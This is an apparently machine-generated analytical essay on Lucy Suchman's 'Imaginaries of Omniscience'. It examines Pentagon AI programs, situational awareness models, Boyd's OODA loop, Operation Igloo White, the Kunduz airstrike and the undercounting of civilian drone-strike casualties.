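# Lucy Suchman's "Imaginaries of Omniscience" and the Promise of Complete Military Awareness

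## What the article argues and which programs it examines

*Imaginaries of omniscience* is an article by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman about the United States Department of Defense's plans to automate military intelligence with artificial intelligence. The plans are meant to give commanders "situational awareness", a full and current picture of what is on the battlefield and what it will do next. Suchman argues that no technology can deliver such a picture, because telling enemies from everyone else takes human judgement that sensors cannot replace, and that pursuing it helps to keep wars going. The article came out online in the journal Social Studies of Science in June 2022 and in print in October 2023. Suchman had finished a draft by the summer of 2021, so it describes the programs much as they stood then.

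### Suchman's earlier work and her method

Suchman spent two decades at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a computing laboratory in California, where she began as an intern in 1979 and ended as head of a research group, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. Her doctoral study there became the book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). It argues that people work out what to do as circumstances unfold, using a plan as one resource rather than carrying it out step by step. A machine that has only the plan and a few signals about what its user is doing therefore soon loses track of the situation. In "Imaginaries of Omniscience", Suchman applies a similar doubt to the battlefield.

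Suchman moved to Lancaster University in England in 2000. In *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (2021), she says the move let her return to an early interest in anti-militarism. She has since joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that opposes autonomous weapons.

Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) dealt with Project Maven, a Pentagon program to detect objects in drone video with machine learning. It argued that when the military talks about precision, it confuses hitting a chosen target with choosing the right one. It also quoted Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who predicted that soldiers would have "the power of perfect omniscience over their area of operations". Suchman's 2022 article examines this larger promise of omniscience.

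Suchman closely reads military briefings and reports, Pentagon memoranda and contracting papers, and two public meetings of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body that advised Congress. She herself transcribed the meetings, which took place on 25 January and 17 February 2021. She relies on other scholars and on journalists for accounts of what happens on the ground. She did no fieldwork inside a command and tested no system, and in the interview with Gross she gives lack of access as a main reason. Microsoft, for example, invited her to advise on the ethics of its headset for soldiers, but she would never have been free to speak about it publicly. The article is therefore good evidence of what officials promised and assumed, but it cannot establish how often a given system is right.

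### Two borrowed ideas

The term "imaginaries" in the title comes from science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. An imaginary is a shared picture of a desirable future that guides what institutions fund and build. In a later essay, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, Suchman applies the term to the hoped-for futures that sustain military investment, and gives the data company Palantir's battle-management software as an example. An imaginary can be achievable, as shared pictures of railways and vaccines were later made real. Suchman therefore has to argue separately that the Pentagon's picture is out of reach.

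Her second idea, the "closed world", is the historian Paul Edwards's name for the Cold War vision of a globe that computers could watch and control as one system. Edwards traces it to the Truman doctrine of containing communism. In *Eindämmung*, he dates the doctrine to the spring of 1947 (Suchman's article has 1946) and points out that "containment" suggests a container, a space that American military power has surrounded and sealed. Computers supported this vision by running real air-defence and command systems, and also by making total control look feasible when it was not. Suchman quotes Edwards's term for the second effect, "ideological mirage".

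There is also a narrower sense, from AI research. A program does well in a "microworld", a simplified setting whose objects and rules the programmer has fixed in advance. Suchman's example, in the AI Now Institute's *What is AI*, is the factory assembly line, where robots succeed because engineers have arranged the surroundings to suit them and people handle what the robots cannot. Nobody can control the conditions of a war in this way, especially when the enemy has every reason to disrupt them.

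### Igloo White

Edwards opens his account with Operation Igloo White, the American attempt to monitor the Ho Chi Minh Trail with electronic sensors. North Vietnam used the trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungle of Laos, to send troops and supplies to the war in the South. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who had lost faith in bombing the North, took up a proposal for a barrier of mines and sensors. He went ahead despite opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the electronic part was working by the end of 1967.

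The Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the system worked. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors, in strings of five or six so that at least three of each string would survive. Some hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up sound, while others stuck in the earth and registered vibration. The signals were too weak to travel far, so relay planes circled day and night and passed them to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. There, two of the most powerful IBM computers of the day matched each signal to the sensor's position. A moving convoy set off one sensor after another and appeared on the screens as a white "worm" crawling over a map grid, as Edwards writes in *The Closed World*. The centre worked out the worm's speed and direction and radioed a map square to waiting jets. The pilots bombed an area because, as an Air Force general explained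 in 1971, the sensors could not fix the position of any single truck.

Officials were delighted with the barrier. In 1971 one officer told a magazine, "We wire the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine," and added that the enemy had nothing left to hide behind. General William Westmoreland had at first thought the barrier "highly theoretical", but by 1969 he was forecasting an automated battlefield within ten years, in a speech quoted in Suchman's *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025). The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that.

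Senate staff observed in April 1971 that the latest total of claimed truck losses was larger than the number of trucks the American embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75 percent. Edwards, in *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, treats this gap between official success and independent assessment as one of the lessons of the case. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark, quoted by the Air & Space Forces Association, later defended the official figures, finding that North Vietnam's truck imports roughly kept pace with the claimed losses. But imports rose most in 1971, when Hanoi was preparing an invasion, and Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, thinks the North was more likely stocking up for the invasion than replacing losses.

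Nalty's book is the Air Force's own official history, yet it is critical of the system. The surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion. Sensors could detect traffic only on roads that the Americans already knew about, and the trail may have had 12,000 miles of roads and paths. The North Vietnamese hunted the devices down or, by one general's account, could fool them with recordings of truck noise. General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the responsible air force, doubted that anyone could prove that the night attacks guided by sensors had "killed a single truck". In March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and several divisions. An intelligence colonel told Congress that the sensors had registered unusual traffic beforehand. The traffic had not revealed, however, that Hanoi had changed its tactics from infiltration to open invasion. Nalty concludes that the airmen had spent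 almost five years trying "to do the impossible".

This episode shows that officials can mistake a flow of signals for knowledge, even for years, but not that every later system must fail. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst who studied the surprise of 1972, thought that sensors could have caught the build-up if there had been many more of them and if reconnaissance had found most of the roads. He objected that this would have taken too much money and too many lives. Nalty adds that the devices worked well around the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh and might do so again in open desert. Cheap drones and satellites weaken the objection about cost, but they do not solve a problem that General Lucius Clay raised late in 1972, when planners wanted to police a ceasefire with the same sensors. Clay doubted that the devices could tell friendly, enemy and neutral traffic apart. The question hardly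 came up during the bombing because the Air Force treated whatever moved on the trail as hostile, a label that came from the planners. Suchman is most concerned with this problem of telling traffic apart.

### From the war on terror to the AI commission

Suchman updates the idea of the closed world by drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Masco, whose book *The Theater of Operations* (2014) compares the late 1940s with the years after 11 September 2001. Masco finds that in both periods the government named new dangers, set up new institutions to fight them and rallied the public through fear. The Cold War had one main adversary, but the later campaign was directed at any catastrophe that terrorists might one day cause, so it had no natural end. Masco also argues that preparing for such futures helps to bring them about, through arms races and the hostility aroused by drone strikes and covert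 action, while existing suffering gets less attention. Suchman quotes this argument as background and does not test it, although her conclusion relies on it heavily.

The AI programs came out of a small group of institutions, all founded within a few years of one another.

| Date | Body or program | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Defense Innovation Board | Brings advice from technology executives and university leaders to the Secretary of Defense |
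| April 2017 | Project Maven | Detects and labels objects in drone video |
| June 2018 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Speeds up the use of AI across the department |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 | NSCAI | Advises Congress and the President; final report March 2021 |
| In planning in 2021 | Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) | Links the sensors and weapons of all the services |

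The same few people were involved in several of these efforts. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board and then the NSCAI. As Deputy Secretary of Defense, Robert Work signed the memorandum that set up Maven, and he later led the NSCAI with Schmidt. General Jack Shanahan ran Maven and then the Joint AI Center.

Suchman emphasises who sat on the commission. Its members came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and In-Q-Tel (the intelligence agencies' investment fund), from the defence and intelligence agencies, and from universities with large Pentagon grants, such as Caltech and Carnegie Mellon. All of them, she writes, arguably stood to gain from more spending on AI. Schmidt nevertheless called them "a representative team of America". Suchman later examined universities' role with two colleagues in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder,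 Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), which studied the Pentagon's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those that addressed AI researchers.

The commission still had a serious case. Schmidt said that companies had overtaken the government in AI, so the armed forces would have to bring in commercial technology. The commission also pointed to China as a rival in the field. It expected AI-enabled weapons to spread whatever the United States did. It argued that these weapons would cut the time for some decisions from minutes to seconds, faster than people can think, and that a military without similar machines could not respond. Work added that machines might misidentify fewer targets than people do, and that it would be wrong not to find out. Suchman replies that the commission treated every weakness of AI as a reason to spend more on it, and so never considered leaving a system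 unbuilt. Her complaint about the range of options is fair, but the argument from competition does not depend on who makes it. The commission's membership may explain why it did not ask some questions, but its forecasts could still be right.

### The argument in five premises

Suchman does not number her claims. The division below is an editorial one, meant to show which parts can stand without the others.

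1. **The programs pursue complete, integrated, real-time awareness.** The evidence is mostly what officials said. In the vision of JADC2 that Suchman quotes from the trade press, "everything on the battlefield" is digitally linked. Defenders can object that "omniscience" is her word and not the commission's. Work told the January meeting that AI tools would not always be right, only right more often than people facing a flood of data.

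2. **They assume a world that exists apart from those who observe it.** On this view, which Suchman calls objectivist, the facts of a situation are already there, and the task is to detect them and pass them on quickly. She finds it in the military's standard models of awareness, including the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Against it she sets the idea of situated knowledge: what people know depends on their position, their categories and their purposes. Nobody needs to doubt that the truck is there. Her complaint is that the models leave out how the observers sort what they see, and how their own presence and attacks change the scene.

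3. **Who counts as an enemy is not simply there in the data.** A camera can register a man, a vehicle and a route. Whether the man is a fighter depends on law, on what he is doing at that moment and on what the watchers already believe about people like him. Software that learns from past labels takes over the judgements of whoever did the labelling.

4. **More data and more connections therefore add complexity and do not end uncertainty.** Each new sensor produces material that someone must interpret, and each new link is one more thing that can fail or come under attack. The Pentagon then buys further tools to manage the result. This is the premise most open to test, since a system could in principle add complexity and still leave commanders less often mistaken.

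5. **The pursuit of closure prolongs conflict and depends on public ignorance.** By closure Suchman means bringing the whole field of war under observation and control. Strikes that kill the wrong people make new enemies, and these justify the next round of surveillance. The cycle can continue, she argues, because governments keep their own citizens in the dark about who has died. She wants investigative journalists to supply the missing knowledge, and she wants governments to presume everyone killed in a strike innocent until they can show otherwise.

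Her conclusion is that the United States should demilitarize and put comparable resources into diplomacy.

The call for demilitarization is the article's largest inferential leap. Someone could agree that data alone never settles who is an enemy and conclude only that strikes need stricter rules or that machines that pick human targets should be banned. Suchman has worked for such limits herself and has spoken at United Nations events. In the interview with Gross, she calls this work "incredibly important but also really limiting", because it means accepting that every state will stay armed and trying only to prevent the worst. Her case for demilitarization also needs the fifth premise, and with it Masco's claim that American military dominance creates more danger than it prevents. A reader who thinks that dominance also deters attacks will disagree with her here, even if they accept everything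 she says about sensors and data.

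## Situational awareness and the OODA loop

Suchman's first two premises concern what the armed forces mean by knowing a battlefield. She bases them on her reading of a psychological account of situational awareness and a fighter pilot's account of how people decide in combat, two models that military writers often combine.

### Three levels of awareness

The standard definition of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who later became chief scientist of the United States Air Force. (Suchman's article misprints her name as "Micah".) Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, and much of the early research on awareness dealt with fighter cockpits. Endsley's definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. In Endsley and Jones's *Situation Awareness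 Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (1997), a report for an Air Force laboratory, the definition limits the elements to those "within a volume of time and space" and the projection to "the near future". The wording Suchman quotes omits both limits, which makes the goal sound more ambitious.

Suppose a pilot picks up an unknown aircraft on radar. Its position, height, speed and heading belong to the first level. At the second level, the pilot interprets this information. The aircraft looks like an attacker because it is flying low towards a friendly base and ignoring radio calls. At the third level, the pilot expects it to come within firing range in two minutes. But it may be a civilian jet with a broken radio, looking for somewhere to land. The radar readings would be the same in either case, so the pilot's mistake would be in interpreting them.

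In Endsley and Jones's example, a pilot sees several aircraft and recognises them as enemy fighters, which they count as part of the first level, perception. The pilot then matches the formation to a remembered type (level two), foresees the likely attack (level three) and takes the evasive action taught for that situation. This is a plausible account of expert flying, but it treats the judgement "enemy" as something the pilot simply perceives, which is the habit Suchman objects to. Endsley and Jones also cite a study of 183 decisions by tactical commanders, in which 95 percent came from recognising the type of situation. People who decide this way rarely compare alternatives, so a judgement like "enemy" largely determines what they do.

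The model has practical uses. Most of the American pilots lost in the air war over Vietnam went down in their first ten missions, before they had learned to read such situations quickly, so the Air Force set up realistic exercises to give crews that experience in advance. Endsley and Jones are also warier of technology than Suchman's account suggests. They point out that the command centre in the 1991 Gulf War could handle over 700,000 phone calls and 152,000 messages a day, already more than people could absorb. They insist that awareness exists only in a person's mind, so no machine creates it merely by producing information. They also warn that automation can make crews slower to notice a fault, and that crews with different experience may understand the same data differently.

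Suchman's second premise, that the military assumes a world independent of its observers, has better support in Endsley and Jones's account of how information travels. It passes from the world to a sensor, then to a display and then to a person. Each step can introduce "transmission error", which they define as a loss of information. The account therefore treats information as complete at the start and does not allow for what people add on the way, such as the label "hostile". Although Endsley and Jones say that uncertainty always accompanies war, they also want systems that "cut through the fog of war" and provide "accurate and complete information".

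### Boyd's loop and its variants

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) comes from John Boyd, an Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. In the simple version, a pilot sees an opponent turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a response, carries it out and looks again. The usual lesson is that whoever completes the loop faster wins. Endsley and Jones use this version and credit it to Boyd. They place awareness in the first two steps and say that "information dominance" aims to shorten one's own loop and lengthen the enemy's.

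Boyd never drew that circle in his works. According to *Boyd's OODA Loop* (Richards, 2020), Boyd described the loop informally in much this way for about twenty years, but came to see the problem with a fixed sequence. The British officer Jim Storr illustrated the problem with army divisions. A division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so its loop should take 36 hours. Yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster, because they did not wait to finish acting before they observed again.

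The diagram Boyd eventually drew dates from 28 June 1995, according to Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean*. In the version in his *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation includes cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience and new information, along with taking ideas apart and recombining them. One arrow runs from orientation back to observation, because what people already believe influences what they look for. Another runs straight to action, bypassing the decision step. Richards thinks most actions in a fight should take this route, without explicit orders. Boyd labels the decision a hypothesis and the action a test.

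Suchman traces the loop's connection to cybernetics, the theory of feedback control. A thermostat, the simplest case, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has set, switches the heating on or off and measures again. Similarly, in Joel Lawson's 1981 model of military command, forces sense the environment, compare it with the state their commander wants and act to reduce the difference. The environment has its own box in Lawson's diagram. In 2005 Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, proposed a "dynamic OODA loop" that would join Boyd's ideas to this tradition. He thought Boyd's feedback arrows already put the loop "in the cybernetic camp", and he wanted a model to include the environment that a decision-maker's actions affect.

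### What the models leave out

Suchman argues that these models treat the openness of a war zone, including the military's own effects on it, "either as 'input' to the system or as outside the system's boundaries". They therefore leave out how military action and military categories help create the situation that observers then report. She does not claim that the models ignore the effects of action, which feedback registers.

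Military action can help create the situation it responds to. For example, a pilot turns towards an unknown aircraft and locks on with radar. The other crew take fright and swerve, which the pilot sees as an aggressive manoeuvre. A feedback model can register the swerve, but only as a new fact about the other aircraft, even though the pilot partly caused it. Boyd's diagram handles this better than Lawson's because one of its labels is "unfolding interaction with environment", and a pilot who took that label seriously might consider whether their own actions had contributed to the swerve.

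A feedback system can meet its goal without checking whether the goal, or the categories that define it, are right. A thermostat can keep a room at the set temperature without detecting that the room's real problem is damp. An air force can likewise bring the number of hostile aircraft in a zone closer to its target of zero while its definition of "hostile" includes civilian jets. Suchman traces this omission to the beginnings of cybernetics. A 1943 paper held that a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism shows purposeful behaviour, and she quotes the rejoinder that torpedoes do not define or select their own goals.

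Leaving politics out of the model seems defensible for the cockpit, because every model leaves something out and a pilot with seconds to spare needs help with attention. It is harder to defend when planners apply the model to a whole theatre of war, where they have time to ask who the people below are and where the answer may change because of what their own forces do. Endsley and Jones extended it in this way when they applied a model developed for individual crews to a future force that would need "global awareness", meaning frequently updated information from any location on earth.

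### How open Boyd's theory was

Suchman describes the loop as promising "dynamic homeostasis", a balance maintained by constant adjustment. This is hard to defend as a description of Boyd's view. In his 1995 briefing, quoted by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025), Boyd describes the loop as "open-ended" and far from equilibrium, and reality as "uncertain, ever-changing, and unpredictable".

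Boyd had held something like this view since "Destruction and Creation", a short paper of September 1976. His collaborator Spinney, in *Evolutionary Epistemology* (2019), regards the paper as central to the loop. In it, Boyd argued that people who keep refining a closed set of concepts from the inside will find that the concepts fit the world less and less. He drew loosely on three results from mathematics and physics: Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder in an isolated system tends to grow. His remedy was to break up the old concepts and build new ones with material from outside. *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (Slightly East of New, 2012) explains that these new concepts become the decision models people use in the later loop.

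Antoine Bousquet, who studies the influence of science on warfare, therefore separates Boyd from the cybernetic tradition. In *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2009), he treats Boyd as a theorist of uncertainty and groups him with the sciences of chaos and complexity. Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote his doctorate on Boyd, reads him similarly. In a passage quoted in Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Osinga credits Boyd with bringing "open complex adaptive systems" into strategic theory.

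These readings show that Boyd did not believe in Edwards's closed world. They also show that his position is close to Suchman's, since in his diagram culture and experience shape what anyone observes. Suchman reproduces this diagram and reports Richards's point that Boyd never drew the loop as a circle, but she still classifies it as cybernetics.

But her criticism of what institutions made of the loop still holds. The Air Force's 1997 report printed the circle under Boyd's name. Grant Hammond, in the foreword to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), agrees that people have widely misread the loop as a recipe for speed. He adds that Boyd fought the Pentagon over expensive high-technology weapons and liked to say "People first, ideas second, and things third". Those views make his work an odd basis for promoting a network of sensors. Not all military researchers accept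 the loop, either. In *Modernizing Our Cognitive Model*, written at Canada's defence research agency, Bryant calls it outdated as a model of human thinking and proposes another.

Part of her criticism applies even to Boyd's own theory, which takes for granted who the enemy is. Boyd wanted his side to keep its concepts open so that it could shatter the enemy's by spreading "uncertainty, confusion, disorder, panic, chaos". He also wanted a force to share one outlook, so that its members could act together without waiting for orders. If that outlook is wrong about who is dangerous, everyone will make the same mistake, and there may be no explicit decision for anyone to object to. Boyd's safeguard was for members to stay in constant contact with the outside world and with one another. Richards warns that rigid dogma can also produce harmony, though it rarely produces initiative.

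### The quarrel among human-factors researchers

In 2015 Endsley replied to her critics that their objections rested on misunderstandings of her model. The 1997 report supports her on at least one point, since it already described goals and expectations as steering what crews notice. It also warned that a briefing before a mission makes people quicker to see what they expect and more likely to make mistakes when they encounter something else. Her model therefore does not treat awareness as a simple transfer of information from sensor to mind, even if its account of lost information resembles one.

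The psychologist John Flach answered her in *Situation Awareness* (2015) by contrasting two views of the mind. One focuses on structures inside the head and ends up treating mind and world as separate systems. The other, which he calls triadic, understands mind as a means of adapting to what situations demand. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to another critic of the concept, attributes awareness, and its loss when things go wrong, to whole systems of people and equipment. Wickens (2015), in a commentary that shares Flach's main title, strongly endorsed the concept as useful and noted the difficulty of its third level, projection.

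Flach's objection to separating mind from world is close to Suchman's, and Endsley's reply does not settle it. But the human-factors researchers disagree mainly about where awareness resides and how to improve it. They want crews to do a given task well, whereas Suchman asks who set the task and whether the people on the screen belong in the category it assigns them, questions that a better model of attention would not answer.

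*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) reports that military systems under test are often required to maintain or improve situational awareness, yet testers have no single standard way to measure it. Buyers can therefore require situational awareness without an agreed way to check whether a system meets the requirement.

### Does anyone promise omniscience?

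Palmer Luckey has used the word "omniscience", but he has a commercial interest in
 the idea because he sells weapons. Robert Work of the NSCAI is a better test of Suchman's argument. At the commission's January 2021 meeting, Work gave an informed account of Boyd and said that orientation matters more than decision. He said the aim was to ensure "that the commander's perceived reality equals actual reality". He argued that AI tools could help because actual reality was getting harder to make out, and he guaranteed that they would be right more often than people facing "an avalanche and tsunami of data".

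Work was making two claims, and Suchman's argument does not affect them equally. One is the ideal that perception should equal reality, which her argument defeats, at least for the judgements that matter most to her. Anyone checking a commander's picture of reality can only compare it with another picture, which also depends on someone's categories. This matters a great deal when judging whether a man on a road is a fighter, but hardly at all when locating a ship, since different observers will agree closely enough on its position.

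Showing that machines make fewer mistakes than people requires a fair test, not perfect knowledge. Machines may well pass such a test on a task like counting aircraft on a runway, and nothing in Suchman's article shows otherwise. But her argument limits where such a test is very informative. To score a machine on telling fighters from civilians, somebody must first supply the right answers. If those answers come from the same analysts whose judgement is in doubt, a high score shows only that the machine agrees with them. Work gave no figures to back his guarantee in the passage Suchman quotes.

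"Omniscience" therefore fairly describes the ideal, but not what Work expected the tools to achieve. Suchman could answer that an ideal can still direct spending even if nobody expects to reach it. She and two colleagues later looked for signs of this in research funding.

### The ideal in research funding

Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 solicitations, or calls for research proposals, from the American government's public grants website. They narrowed these to the 9,292 from the Pentagon, then to the 7,187 documents in PDF format. They built a searchable database and sorted passages by theme with a statistical model. They also grouped near-identical titles to find programs that the Pentagon announces repeatedly. They then closely read three such programs of "basic research", along with a selection from 101 search results on AI from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research.

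They call the pattern "one small problem". In a call for research, funders praise a method, admit that it does not yet work under realistic conditions and ask for work to close the gap. A 2011 call includes the observation that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" better than it does average people. A 2018 call cites the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, and several calls from that period excluded it from funding. By 2021 funders had begun to treat AI as inevitable in their calls, while still listing serious faults.

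Situational awareness is a recurring ideal. In 2010, DARPA's Mind's Eye program aimed to develop a camera for unmanned ground vehicles that would recognise actions and predict what came next. In the program's illustration, a boy carries a box towards a soldier, and the system predicts that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues remark that in other operations a soldier might shoot the child. The same image would support either forecast, depending on what the viewer already believed about the boy. A 2017 call for "persistent, global surveillance architectures" with real-time updates is close to the vision Suchman attributes to the Pentagon. By 2022, a successor to the camera idea again included a human analyst working alongside the machine.

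These documents are good evidence for the first premise, because they show funders asking both universities and weapons companies for broad, continuous awareness in their own words. They are weaker evidence that the pursuit is futile, because almost any call for research, in medicine as much as in defence, names some progress and a problem that remains. Showing that the promise always recedes would require checking which of these problems researchers later solved. They have solved some of them. For example, software now routinely describes the actions in ordinary video, which was a good part of the goal of Mind's Eye in 2010.

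Widder and colleagues call their findings indicative and did not try to measure how common the pattern is. They chose DARPA calls that referred to AI and the battlefield, so their sample cannot show what share of Pentagon research has this aim. The calls describe what the agency hoped to buy. Widder and colleagues did not study the contracts that followed, so their findings do not show who received the money, what the recipients built or whether any commander ended up better informed.

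## Identifying a target and counting the dead

A bomb can land exactly where its crew aimed it and still kill the wrong people. Engineers can measure how well a weapon hits its aim point, commonly by the radius within which half of the shots land. Target identification, which means deciding who or what may be attacked, has no comparable measure. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, whom Suchman quotes, observes that a weapon able to destroy exactly the person you choose makes you no better at choosing. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), who favour military AI, agree. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a report for the research organisation CNA, they write that a guided weapon does not protect civilians whom its users have mistaken for a military target.

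Suchman's third premise goes further, since it makes the choice of target partly a legal and political question.

### What makes someone a lawful target

International humanitarian law allows forces to attack combatants but not civilians. In a war between regular armies, uniforms distinguish most combatants from civilians. Insurgents seldom wear them, so a soldier has to judge by conduct. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain it when they try to surrender. A man's status can therefore change within minutes without any change in his appearance. A soldier who sees a man digging beside a road may have to judge whether he is burying a bomb, which would make him a target, or clearing a ditch, which would not.

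Nicola Perugini and Neve Gordon (2017), on whom Suchman draws, call the arrangement that produces such judgements an "apparatus of distinction". It includes drones, data analysis and the legal reasoning that operators use to decide what to look for. Perugini and Gordon studied American drone attacks in Pakistan and Israel's 2014 attacks on Gaza, and they argue that the apparatus helps create the ambiguity it is supposed to resolve. In their account, it treats the places where civilians live as battlefields and increases the number of people classed as something between civilian and combatant, whom a military can then justify attacking.

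Opposing forces create some of this ambiguity. In Iraq in 2003, according to CNA (2018), the Iraqi army used human shields, and the Fedayeen Saddam militia fought without uniforms. But soldiers sometimes cause the behaviour they then read as hostile. Lewis and Ilachinski describe troops who used green lasers to warn approaching drivers to stop. Some drivers took green to mean "go", and the troops fired on them when they kept coming.

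### The Kunduz airstrike

Suchman's main example is a 2009 NATO airstrike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. She takes it from Christiane Wilke's *Seeing and Unmaking Civilians in Afghanistan* (2017), which relies on transcripts and documents that the NATO-led force assembled.

Taliban fighters had stolen two trucks carrying fuel for NATO troops, and the trucks had become stuck on a sandbank. A large crowd gathered around them. Colonel Georg Klein, the German officer in charge, watched the scene on grainy live video from a B-1 bomber until the bomber had to leave to refuel. The NATO commander, General Stanley McChrystal, had restricted airstrikes to protect civilians, and Klein could get more aircraft only by declaring an imminent threat to troops in contact with the enemy. He declared one, though there were no NATO troops at the site and no clear evidence of a threat.

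The F-15E pilots repeatedly questioned the order. The German controller directing them replied that, according to intelligence, "everybody down there is hostile". Klein called the strike, which killed more than 100 people. Outside investigators never established for certain who they all were, but Suchman thinks the great majority would arguably count as civilians in law.

Better images might have saved some of the people killed. A sharp picture could have shown children or unarmed people, giving the pilots stronger grounds for their doubts. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who suspected two figures digging in a road of planting a bomb. The crew moved to another angle, saw that the two were children and held their fire.

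A better camera would not have corrected the claim about troops in contact, however, because that claim concerned Klein's own side. It also would not have shown what each person was doing at the trucks, since someone helping the Taliban to free a truck and someone collecting fuel to take home could have stood in the same place. Calling everybody hostile made it unnecessary to ask what each person was doing. Wilke also found that loyalties around Kunduz shifted often, while written reports attributed attacks to standard enemies such as "insurgents" or "Taliban". Anyone who later used those reports as data would have seen a conflict that looked much simpler than it was.

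Kunduz was an unusually bad case, but CNA also describes a February 2010 attack in Uruzgan province, before which the watchers had plenty of time and trained help. A Predator drone followed a small convoy for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray and ended up about 12 kilometres from the American troops they were supposedly about to attack. Imagery analysts reported children, and their descriptions were generally less aggressive than those the drone's crew passed on. The troops on the ground never learned that the analysts had mentioned children. Helicopters attacked the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties.

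CNA also cites a comparison in which drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of strikes by manned aircraft, even though drones carry high-resolution cameras. CNA blames a complicated chain of command, poor exchange of information and a belief in the drone's precision that led forces to adopt inadequate procedures. The result applies to one period of one war, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that better surveillance alone leads to better decisions.

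### How a count can hide a mistake

After a strike, the official count of the dead largely determines whether anyone learns that the identification was wrong. In 2012 the New York Times reported, citing several administration officials, that President Obama had accepted a disputed counting method. The method in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death.

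If a strike kills four fighters and six farmers, all adult men, the record under this rule shows ten dead combatants and no error unless someone looks for evidence about the six farmers. The assumption that led to the strike is also used to judge its success, so a force that counted this way could misidentify most of the people it killed and still report almost perfect accuracy. Suchman also cites a Justice Department memo with a similarly broad definition of an "imminent" threat, which required no clear evidence that a specific attack would come soon.

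Idrees Ahmad, writing about Pakistan for Al Jazeera in 2011 and in the journal Journalism in 2016, showed how doubtful numbers come to look like research. Officials, almost always unnamed, tell reporters how many "militants" a drone has killed. Think tanks add up the press reports, and journalists then cite the totals. Nobody in this chain has systematically checked who the dead were. Ahmad calls the result "magical realism" because careful addition conceals fantastical inputs. He also points out that officials declared some known targets dead several times, and that each time but the last, either someone else had died or nobody had.

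The same thing happened in northern Syria. In July 2016, American special forces bombed what they took for three Islamic State "staging areas" near the hamlet of Tokhar and reported 85 fighters killed. In reporting for the New York Times that appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Azmat Khan found that they had hit houses.

Somalia has some of the widest gaps between official and independent counts. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) compares an official total of two civilian deaths since 2007 with an estimate of 71 to 139 by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. A later Airwars count, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives an estimate of 91 to 167 and an official figure of five. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty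 estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, which has left outsiders with less to compare.

### Robert Work's moral argument

Robert Work drew a different lesson from human error. At the AI commission's meeting in February 2021, he began with a Center for Naval Analyses study. He said it had found that misidentification caused half of the strikes on non-combatants and other protected targets in Afghanistan, and that people had made all of those mistakes. He argued that AI might identify targets better, but admitted that this was a hypothesis "to be proven". He therefore thought it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis".

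Work's main figure is sound. CNA's 2018 paper attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, and Lewis and Ilachinski repeat the finding. He thought the study covered "almost a thousand engagements". Lewis and Ilachinski say CNA has analysed about 2,000 incidents, but that total includes other wars, such as those in Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

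The figure supports less than Work suggests. It is a share of the attacks that harmed civilians, so it does not measure how often soldiers misidentify people in general and cannot serve as an error rate to compare with a machine's. People made the decisions in that war, so it is unsurprising that they made all the mistakes. Machines had already made some elsewhere. CNA recounts that in Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence system classified an American Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the battery into operating mode without checking the available information. Seconds later the system automatically fired a missile, which killed the pilot.

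Whether AI would identify targets better depends on the kind of mistake. Some mistakes are errors of perception, where everyone would agree on the right answer if they had seen what was there. One example is what Lewis and Ilachinski call misassociation, in which drone operators following a fighter's vehicle start following a civilian one without noticing the swap. Software that compares the two vehicles could alert them. Software could also detect people who wander into the target area after the operator has zoomed in, or a red cross that is hard to make out through an infrared sight.

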